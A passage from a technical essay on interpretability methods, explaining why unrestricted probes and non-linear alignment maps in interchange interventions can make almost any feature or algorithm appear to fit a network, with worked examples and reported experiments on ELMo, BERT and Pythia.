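A probe that can be any function can find features that a linear probe misses because of how the network encodes them. But with unlimited training data, it can recover every feature computable from the network's input, whether or not the network computed that feature, and even if the network is untrained.

### The argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information. The entropy H(T) of a feature T is our uncertainty about its value in bits, so a feature with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the activation R. The mutual information is the difference:

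I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A probe gives a lower bound on this quantity. If H_q(T | R) is the probe's average cross-entropy loss in bits, it can't be smaller than H(T | R), and therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex.

1. Processing can't add information about the input. If S is the input text, the network computes R from S alone, so R can't reveal anything about T that S doesn't. This is the data-processing inequality, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
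2. An injective layer doesn't lose any information either. Each activation then comes from only one input, so some function maps R back to S. Applying the inequality to that function gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities must be equal.
3. An unrestricted probe can use all of this information. It can map the activation back to the input and then compute the feature from the input.

None of these steps depends on training or on what the network does with the feature. In the earlier example, a and b are each +1 or −1, and the feature is "same sign". If a layer has one neuron, h = a + 2b, then h is 3 or −3 when the signs agree and 1 or −1 when they differ, so a probe that checks whether |h| exceeds 2 is always right. The layer contains the full 1 bit about the feature, although it only computed a weighted sum and the probe did the comparison.

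If the network involves no randomness, its answer is a function of the input. An unrestricted probe on the first layer could therefore predict the final answer by carrying out the computation of all the later layers. Its success would not show that the network had computed the answer by the first layer. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the activations.

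Real probes are far from perfect. In one experiment, researchers trained MLP probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's activations and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information about part of speech than fastText's vectors, because anyone who recovers the word from an activation can look up its fastText vector. But the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The probes could not learn the ideal readout from the available data, even though the researchers trained 50 for each estimate and kept the best. An ordinary MLP probe is therefore not guaranteed to succeed, but how much we can conclude from its success depends on what that probe can learn.

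### Are transformers injective?

Pimentel and colleagues assumed injectivity, meaning that different inputs produce different activations, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. If the initial parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, no two prompts produce the same final activation at their last position. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

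Normalisation and attention can map different vectors to the same one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary vectors, but are invertible if the inputs are restricted to text.

The proof considers two different prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's parameters θ:

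D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

If all the network's components are smooth enough, D is a real-analytic function, meaning a power series describes it near every point. It is then either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters for which D isn't zero, for example by making an attention head pick out the first token where the prompts differ. D therefore isn't zero everywhere, so random parameters have probability zero of causing a collision. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Gradient descent can stretch and bend regions of parameter space, but it almost never squashes a region with volume into one without, so training doesn't create collisions.

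The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. A layer with 4,096 neurons of 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible activations. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 3,900-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share an activation. Nikolaou and colleagues also mention that non-smooth components can cause collisions.

In practice, collisions seem to be very rare. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of ordinary prompts and found none in any of the models or layers. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. They also found none after rounding the models' weights to as few as 4 bits, although this is not the same as rounding the activations.

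Any difference between two activations is enough to distinguish them when calculating exact mutual information, but that difference can be very small. The smallest distance between two prompts' activations in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, so someone reading the activations with errors larger than 0.0005 could confuse the two prompts.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their method runs the model on one candidate token after another until the activation matches, then moves to the next position. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations, but it needed the activation at every position. So at least one practical readout recovers the whole text, and we could compute any feature of the text from that, but the readout contains a copy of the network.

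Some researchers regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing, because it means a failed probe can't be due to missing information. But injectivity also guarantees that an unrestricted probe will succeed.

### Why every repair favours some encodings

We can turn the activations of any injective layer into those of any other by mapping them back to the input and then forward through the other layer. All injective layers, trained or untrained, are therefore different encodings of the same information. A score can distinguish a trained injective layer from an untrained one only if it is higher for some encodings than for others. Sutter and colleagues describe a similar problem for causal tests, where they find no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

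Researchers have proposed several such scores. They differ in where the preference comes from and how easy it is to see.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe's performance with its ability to learn random labels. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can only learn these labels by identifying each word and memorising its label. Its selectivity is

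accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a layer has one neuron, and its value is 1, 2 and 3 for the verbs "eat", "sing" and "write", and 4, 5 and 6 for the nouns "cat", "moon" and "table". A threshold at 3.5 separates the verbs from the nouns perfectly, and so does a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each value. In the control task, labels are assigned by coin toss. Suppose "eat", "write" and "table" are labeled as nouns and the other three as verbs. The best threshold now gets only four words right, while the lookup table still gets all six, so only the threshold is selective.

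Suppose another layer encodes the same words in the order "eat", "cat", "sing", "moon", "write", "table", so that verbs have odd values and nouns have even ones. This layer is also injective. The table below compares the two layers and adds a probe that gives one answer for odd values and another for even ones. Each cell shows how many words a probe gets right on the real task, how many it gets right on the control task, and the difference.

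| Probe | Verbs 1–3, nouns 4–6 | Verbs odd, nouns even |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Odd or even | 4 − 4 = 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Lookup table | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

Selectivity penalises the ability to memorise, so a nonlinear probe can score as well as a linear one. The odd-or-even probe is as selective on the second layer as the threshold is on the first. But a researcher who didn't think of that probe and tried only thresholds and lookup tables would find no selective probe for the second layer, and might conclude that the layer doesn't represent parts of speech.

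Hewitt and Liang's main experiment used the first layer of ELMo, an early language model with recurrent layers, and 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Accuracy can also be a poor measure of what a network learned in training. The larger MLP probe scored 97.1% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input, almost the same as on the trained layer.

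Results were harder to interpret for a more complex task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. An MLP probe scored 92.3%, and a simpler probe that uses only products of the two words' activations scored 89.0%. But the MLP also scored higher on the control task, with 93.0% to the simpler probe's 82.4%. The MLP's advantage could come from non-linear information about syntax or from its greater capacity to learn the task, and selectivity can't distinguish between these explanations.

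Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible model for a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people must memorise words to learn a language. They also point out that a control task gives each word one fixed label, even though a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

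*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on the control task, which uses random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective. Activations contain a lot of information about which word the model is reading, and some encodings make that information easier to use than others. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

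A control task also tests only the shortcut it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will solve a task after an activation from its written reasoning is patched in. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

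The safer conclusion from high selectivity is that this kind of probe learns the real labels more easily than the random ones. Barez and colleagues go further and describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

### The length of a description

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because labels it predicts with high probability take few bits to send, but Bob must also have the probe.

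With the online code, Alice never sends the probe itself. She sends a first block of labels without using any predictions, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to compress the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If there are K possible labels and t₁ of them in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | its activations),

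where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the rule from few examples gives a short code.

An alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a distribution β. The length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − the average of Σ log₂ p(label | activation) over weights drawn from β.

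The first term measures how far the weights have moved from the agreed prior, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the labels.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo using Hewitt and Liang's data. The table shows the online code's results, in thousands of bits, next to the accuracy of an ordinary MLP probe with two hidden layers.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
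|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random labels than for real ones, but the code for the random labels was almost twice as long. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, it was more accurate for the random labels in eight of ten settings, but the code for the real labels was shorter in all ten.

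They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For parts of speech, a probe on the first layer scored 97.8% with the trained layers and 95.7% with the random ones. The online codes differed more, at 192,000 bits for the trained layers and 294,000 for the random ones. The one exception was in judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter with random weights (54,300 bits) than with trained ones (56,800 bits). The online code for this task was still shorter with the trained network.

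The preference for some encodings comes from what Alice and Bob agree on in advance, because this adds no bits to the message. They agree on the type of probe for both codes, plus the prior for the variational code, and the probe's starting point and training method for the online code. In the first layer, "write" is at 3 and "cat" is at 4. If they agree to use thresholds for the six words and Alice starts with these two, their labels fix the threshold and the other four labels need no more bits. No threshold gives all the right labels in the second layer, but a single label would be enough there if they had agreed on the odd-or-even rule instead. More generally, naming a rule takes 1 bit if they give it a prior probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if they give it 1/1,024.

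The preference matters less as the dataset grows, but so does the difference between layers, because the bits needed to learn the rule are spread over more labels. If the probe can eventually learn the best possible predictions, the number of bits per label approaches H(T | R), which is the same for all injective layers. These layers then differ only in the number of bits needed to learn the rule, which depends on the agreed probe and training method.

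Voita and Titov used MLP probes, and the prior for their variational code favoured small ones. An encoding therefore gets a short code if a small MLP can learn it quickly. The onion encoding would probably get a long code, because an ordinary MLP probe could hardly decode it.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the preference part of the definition. A researcher first chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve with the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can achieve without it. The usable information is

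I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original for someone with unlimited computing power. Decrypting the message makes that information usable for everyone else.

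For the "same sign" feature, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess from a and b, so the linear usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer has a neuron equal to ab, the linear usable information rises to 1 bit because the network has made the feature linear. The ordinary mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, so it doesn't reflect this change.

Xu and colleagues tried to recover the order of frames in videos of two moving digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, just as every injective layer has the same information about the input. When V was a family of image-predicting networks, usable information was higher for nearby frames, and the researchers could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. At longer distances the measure became irregular, partly because the predictor overfitted.

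The choice of V also matters for concept erasure. Xu and colleagues found on three standard datasets that methods trained to hide sensitive attributes from one type of network failed to hide them from other types.

This is the most transparent of the proposals, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) accordingly calls usable information "observer-relative". But the definition gives no reason to choose one observer over another. A researcher who chooses linear predictors counts only linear encodings, while one who chooses MLPs counts anything an MLP can read. To draw a conclusion about the network, the researcher needs a reason to think that the chosen predictors read the activation much as the network does.

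### Do later layers justify linear probes?

There seems to be a reason to restrict probes to linear functions, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous activation. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that simple probes have the advantage that they can reveal whether later parts of the network could easily use the information. They had no measure of how easily, and argued that such a measure must be more complicated than counting the layers in an MLP.

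The argument works best for a language model's last activation, because the final step only takes weighted sums of it. Earlier in the network, a successful linear probe shows that the next layer could read the feature with one weighted sum, apart from the normalisation that most transformers apply first. But the next layer's weights are fixed and may not compute that sum. For example, a linear probe could read depth directions in the bracket-matching transformers, but the transformers did not need them.

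A failed linear probe is even weaker evidence about what the next layer can do, because non-linear steps follow immediately. In the earlier erasure example, two ReLU neurons were enough to detect whether a and b have the same sign. An attention head can also do this, because it scores how strongly one position attends to another by multiplying weighted sums of their activations. If one sum equals a and the other equals b, a position's score for attending to itself is ab, which is positive when the signs match.

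Running linear probes on every layer solves part of this problem. If the MLP adds its result to the residual stream, a linear probe on the next layer can find it. But if the attention head uses ab only to decide where to attend, ab may never appear as a direction in any layer, even though the network computes and uses it.

We could instead allow the probe to be any function that the remaining layers could compute with suitable weights. At the last layer, these functions are linear. Near the start of a deep model, they include very complex functions, so a successful probe again proves little. The trained model applies only one of these functions, so a probe that can use any of them can recover a feature that the model ignores.

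## Why a causal test with unrestricted maps proves little

An interchange intervention seems to avoid this problem. A probe produces its own answer, but after a swap the network's remaining layers compute the answer with their weights unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) ranks evidence on a ladder introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with association on the lowest rung, intervention on the second and counterfactuals on the third. By this ranking, swaps provide stronger evidence than probes.

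The paper also warns that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure instead of the network. The alignment map makes up much of that procedure in a swap. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be any invertible function, swaps can confirm almost any algorithm for almost any network.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. An algorithm here is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, that ends in an output. In the equality task, a network judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. One algorithm for this task has the variables "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", and outputs "yes" if their values match. Intervening on the algorithm means fixing a variable at some value and recomputing everything that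 depends on it.

We can intervene on a network in the same way by fixing some of its activations. Suppose that τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i in a chosen set. If i is no intervention at all, this only requires the two to agree on ordinary inputs. The other interventions require them to agree about what would have happened if an intermediate step had turned out differently.

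Versions of the definition differ in the translations they allow. In the strictest version, each variable has its own group of neurons. A looser version first applies an alignment map φ to each layer, then assigns each variable its own group of the new coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map φ⁻¹ turns the mixed coordinates back into an activation. Researchers usually consider only values that some input could produce, because the full set of possible interventions is too hard to analyse.

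Distributed alignment search checks only whether outputs match after swaps, and researchers take high interchange-intervention accuracy as evidence that the whole definition holds.

### A map that does part of the calculation

A small example shows why the choice of map matters. In the equality task, let p be 1 if the first pair is equal and −1 if it isn't, and let q be the same for the second pair. The correct answer is y = pq, where 1 means "yes". Suppose a layer with two neurons has activation (p, y), so it already contains the answer. The remaining layers ignore the first neuron and output "yes" if the second is positive, so they never compare p with q.

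The non-linear map φ(p, y) = (p, py) turns the activation into the algorithm's two variables, p and q. The second coordinate py equals q because y = pq and p² = 1. If a base's first pair is equal and its second pair is not, its activation is (1, −1), and so are its new coordinates. Copying the first coordinate from a source whose first pair is unequal gives (−1, −1). Converting back gives the activation (−1, 1), so the network outputs "yes". The algorithm also outputs "yes", because both pairs are now unequal.

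The same happens for every base and source and for either variable, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. But φ⁻¹ compares the two relations when it multiplies p by q, and the network only reads out the result. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the accuracy that the later layers make the comparison.

No rotation passes this test. Suppose p is 1 in the base and −1 in the source, and both have the same answer y. Copying a rotated coordinate then changes the second neuron by the same amount whether y is 1 or −1. But the swap should reverse the answer in both cases, and adding the same amount can't make both 1 negative and −1 positive.

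The example is adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard, who use a similar circuit to ask whether such a system really implements the two-step algorithm.

### Sutter and colleagues' theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that the alignment maps are unrestricted and the interventions use only values that inputs can produce. The algorithm's intermediate steps can be absurd as long as its answers are correct.

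The idea of the proof is easiest to see for one variable V and a layer with two neurons:

1. Number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The layer is injective, so each input has a different activation.
2. Give the activation of input k the new coordinates (k, k), and assign the first coordinate to V. Each coordinate now identifies the input by itself, and therefore also determines the value of V.
3. Copying V from input 3 to input 1 gives the coordinates (3, 1). No input has these coordinates, so we are still free to choose which activation they correspond to. They identify both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would output for input 1 with the value of V from input 3.
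4. Choose an activation that makes the remaining layers give this output and that isn't already in use. Do the same for every other mixed pair.
5. Send unmixed coordinates such as (1, 1) back to their original activations, so that the network behaves normally when nothing is swapped.

There are always enough activations for step 4. The remaining layers are continuous functions, so if one activation produces an output by a clear margin, all activations in a small region around it produce the same output. That region contains uncountably many points, but a countable list of inputs has only countably many mixed pairs. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the full proof repeats the construction one layer at a time.

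The resulting map is a lookup table. With 1,000 inputs, it has 999,000 entries for mixed pairs, and each entry must make the network produce the output that the algorithm gives for that pair. We can confirm a different algorithm by changing the entries without changing the network.

An unrestricted probe can recover the input and compute a feature from it. The map in the proof does this for two inputs at once, then picks an activation that makes the later layers give the desired output. Running those layers doesn't prevent this, because they will produce any output if they receive the right activation.

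### How realistic the assumptions are

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are countable | To leave unused activations for the swaps | Inputs that can be any real numbers |
| Every layer is injective | So that an activation identifies its input | Layers that discard information |
| Every output is reachable from every layer | So that some activation gives the required output | Final steps with too few dimensions |
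| The algorithm's order of computation fits the network's | To give each variable a place after those it depends on | Algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers |
| The network solves the task | So that it is right when nothing is swapped | Any model that makes mistakes |

The first assumption holds for text and digital images, but not for the equality task, where the objects are vectors of real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so there are only finitely many possible inputs and activations. The proof then needs enough unused activations instead of infinitely many, and a realistic test set is unlikely to use up all the possible activations of a large layer.

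Injectivity is plausible for transformers. Sutter and colleagues proved it for untrained transformers with random weights, and later work extended the result to trained ones. Other networks can lose information through functions such as ReLU. But in the small network that Sutter and colleagues trained on the equality task, 1,280,000 random inputs all had different activations, and ten repetitions of the check gave the same result.

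The third assumption can fail when a model must choose among many words using few neurons. Suppose the last layer has one neuron, h, and three words have scores h, 2h and 3h. The third word has the highest score if h is positive, and the first does if h is negative. The second word can never have the highest score alone. Language models have far more words than neurons in their last layer, so this could happen to them too, but Sutter and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Grivas and colleagues that found it to be rare in practice.

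The fourth assumption requires one neuron for each variable and at least one spare neuron in every layer to carry information about earlier variables forward. Large models have enough layers and neurons for most algorithms a researcher would propose.

The fifth assumption requires the network to answer every input correctly, which almost no real model does. The proof needs this only when nothing is swapped, because the map must then return the original activation and can't correct the network's mistakes. When V comes from a different input, the map can output an activation that produces the right answer, so a network could get every ordinary input wrong and still score 100% on swaps between different inputs.

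### Equality judgments in a small network

To test whether gradient descent can learn such maps, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment that Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce distributed alignment search. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. They compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best group of them, a rotation, and a reversible network, which can be highly non-linear.

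A reversible network stays invertible by changing half of the vector at a time. It splits the vector into halves u and v and computes

u′ = u + F(v), and then v′ = v + G(u′),

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo this, we subtract G(u′) from v′ to get v, and then F(v) from u′ to get u. F and G don't have to be invertible themselves, so stacking more of these layers or widening them makes the map more flexible.

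The apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. With rotations, the results matched the original study. Accuracy for the algorithm that computes both equalities was high in the first layer but much lower in the third, which suggests that the network computes the equalities early and has combined them into an answer by the third layer. With the reversible network, the best of ten runs was close to perfect in every layer. The (p, y) example shows how both measurements could be correct. If the third layer contains the answer and some trace of one equality, a non-linear map can compute the other equality from them and recompute the answer after a swap.

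Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for networks with random weights, which had not learned anything about equality. The most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

All three kinds of map failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. The theorem's argument suggests that a suitable map should exist, but accuracy stayed near 50%. When the researchers trained the reversible network on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps. With 1,280,000 swaps, it didn't exceed 55% even on its training data. They concluded that the reversible network was probably too small to represent the complicated map the proof describes.

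The distances between activations may explain why this map would be so complicated. The table gives the smallest distance the researchers found between the activations of two inputs, for pairs that agree on both equalities and for pairs that don't.

| Where | Inputs that agree on both equalities | Inputs that differ on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| First layer | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
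| Second layer | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
| Third layer | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The second distance is about twice the first at the input and about 45 times the first by the third layer. The network brings inputs with the same equalities close together, so only very small differences still encode the identity of the first object. A map that swaps this object has to magnify those differences, whereas a map that swaps an equality can use the large ones.

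### Names in language models

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can study at many stages of training. The models had to complete text such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave".

The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. The algorithm outputs the name in the other position. In the sentence about Ann and Ben, the second name is repeated, so the algorithm answers "Ann". If we copy in the variable's value from "Carl and Dora found a coin. Carl gave it to", where the first name is repeated, the answer changes to "Ben".

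Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and made the swaps in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task. When the map was a reversible network, the algorithm still fitted models of all four sizes. The fit was perfect at every size before training, when the weights were random.

The fit was worse for the two smallest models after training than before. The researchers suggest that the activations of small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information in them harder for the map to use. Whatever the cause, a model with random weights scored higher than a trained model of the same size, although neither could do the task. The score can therefore depend more on how easily the map can extract information about the input than on what the model does with it.

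The researchers also tracked the results for the 410-million-parameter model throughout training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Interchange-intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every stage, including with random weights |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
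| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Near-perfect only when fully trained, rising roughly with the model's own accuracy |

The map needed for a near-perfect score thus becomes simpler as the model learns. We would expect this if a flexible map initially performs most of the computation and the model gradually learns to perform it instead. The 8-layer map's final score does not reflect this change, because its score was already near-perfect at the start of training.

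The dip at step 1,000 may have a similar explanation to the poor results for the small trained models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that at this stage the model relies mainly on how common each word is and largely ignores context. Its middle layer may then make information about the sentence harder to use than it would be with random weights.

### The dilemma

Researchers who allow only rotations will miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, such as the symbols in an onion encoding, but allowing any invertible map lets them make almost any algorithm fit. Between these extremes, more complex maps tend to give higher accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the unresolved debate about how complex a probe should be.

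*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, and calls for further theory to complement it. The dilemma still applies when the test is treated as only a necessary condition. Almost every algorithm meets the condition if the maps are unrestricted. Restricting the maps excludes many more algorithms, but it may also exclude the correct one if the network encodes the variables in a form that those maps can't represent.

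The Pythia results suggest one way to choose a map. The rotation's accuracy followed the model's performance, whereas the 8-layer map scored well even when the model had learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to favour the linear representation hypothesis here, but that they can't justify the inference formally. The rotation was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

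Another reason for caution about this inference is that a rotation can do little computation of its own, so it succeeds only when the network has already done most of the computation. We would therefore expect a rotation's accuracy to follow the model's performance whenever the model comes to encode the variable linearly. But a rotation would fail on a variable encoded non-linearly, however well the model had learned the task. The close match in this experiment is evidence about this variable in this model, and it doesn't justify using only rotations elsewhere.

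Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing which maps to allow case by case. If there is reason to think the variables of interest are linear, using only linear maps may be sensible. Otherwise, researchers have to examine the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Restricting the maps removes the guarantee that almost everything will fit, but it doesn't rule out false results. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies, including the one that introduced distributed alignment search with rotations, sometimes found above-chance accuracy in networks with random weights.

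### Maps that researchers can learn

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point too, and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Constructing it requires complete information about the activations and how the later layers respond to them, and like a lookup table, it doesn't cover inputs outside its list.

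Reversible networks could not learn the required map for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they learned accurate maps for the two algorithms based on equalities and for the task with names, as measured on held-out examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest a more general difficulty when they write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. If learning were always that difficult, the theorem would matter little in practice.

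Success on held-out examples shows that a map is more than a lookup table, but not that the network implements the algorithm. The map can also generalise because it has learned the algorithm itself. This probably explains the results for the networks with random weights. Their activations still contain information about the input, and a reversible network used as the map can learn a general rule for comparing two objects or finding a repeated name. The rule works on new examples even though the network being tested never applies it.

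Examples that differ more from the training data provide a harder test. In a further experiment on the task with names, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set. The map had low interchange-intervention accuracy on the new names. The algorithm's variable only records which of two names appears again, so a map that had isolated it should not depend on which names are used. The map's earlier success on held-out sentences evidently relied on familiar names.

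Whether a map generalises therefore depends on which new inputs we try. Failure on new names is good evidence that this map had not found a general variable. Success would be weaker evidence that a map had found one, because a more powerful map, trained on many more names, might learn a rule that works for all of them.

### Which maps explain the network

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a different reply, which starts from an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple accounts of computation make implementing a program trivial, because they require only a correspondence between the physical system's successive states and the program's, and we can find one for almost any system. David Chalmers answered that the system must have separate parts that correspond to parts of the computation, with the same causal relations between them. Geiger, Harding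 and Icard see the new theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument, because it applies even when the causal relations must match.

They accept its conclusion. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, and if that class contains every invertible map, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They argue that this permissive notion is still useful because anyone who has the map can control the network through the algorithm's variables, changing one without disturbing the others. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it.

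We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a network will do on untested inputs, after further training, or on a task we can describe only vaguely. The maps that matter for explanation are those that help with such predictions. If we only wanted to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs for one network at one time, any map that passed the causal test would seem to be enough.

Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes stand in the same relation as two faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. The child only needs to be able to tell an up arrow from a down arrow, because the last step is the same. If the child fails, the original test did not measure a general ability to compare relations.

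We can apply this to the layer that contains (p, y). Its swaps are perfect, so the layer implements the two-step algorithm if we allow non-linear maps. But the network computes y directly from all four objects and has no later step that combines p with q. If it learned to compare arrows, it might not be able to use the result to judge whether two relations match. The two-step algorithm would predict that it could, without good reason, so it would be a poor explanation despite its perfect score.

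Geiger, Harding and Icard think this partly justifies the focus on linear maps. They expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour only if the map picks out structures that the network itself uses, and later layers can easily read a linear encoding. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would cope with variations of a task, such as a change of currency when judging whether a price lies between two numbers. But Geiger, Harding and Icard don't require maps to be linear, because networks may also use curved encodings, and the right class of maps may differ between tasks and between artificial networks and brains.

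This approach relies less on assumptions about encoding than a rule that fixes the class of maps in advance, and more on predictions that researchers can check. It easily handles the untrained language models, because the algorithm for names predicts that they will give the right name, and without a swap they don't. But simply measuring each model's accuracy would have shown the same thing.

The harder cases are trained networks that several algorithms fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that more than one algorithm can align with the same network. To choose between such algorithms by their predictions, a researcher has to find inputs or further training for which those predictions differ. Two algorithms that solve the whole task give the same answers on every ordinary input, so their predictions can differ only about the network's mistakes,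 its behaviour on inputs outside the original task, or what it learns next.

Geiger, Harding and Icard don't say how many correct predictions would be enough, or how different the new inputs must be from the old ones. They expect explanation to require stricter conditions on the maps, adapted to the kind of system under study. Their account gives researchers a reason to prefer some maps to others, but the choice in a particular case still depends on what the researchers want to predict.

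## Checks that separate a real encoding from an artefact

Allowing only linear alignment maps excludes the lookup tables that make every algorithm fit every network, but it doesn't exclude every artefact. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can produce a variable that passes the swap test even though the network never uses it. This variable, which they call a parasite feature, combines a direction that separates the inputs by some property with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

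### How a subject's gender can seem to control a verb

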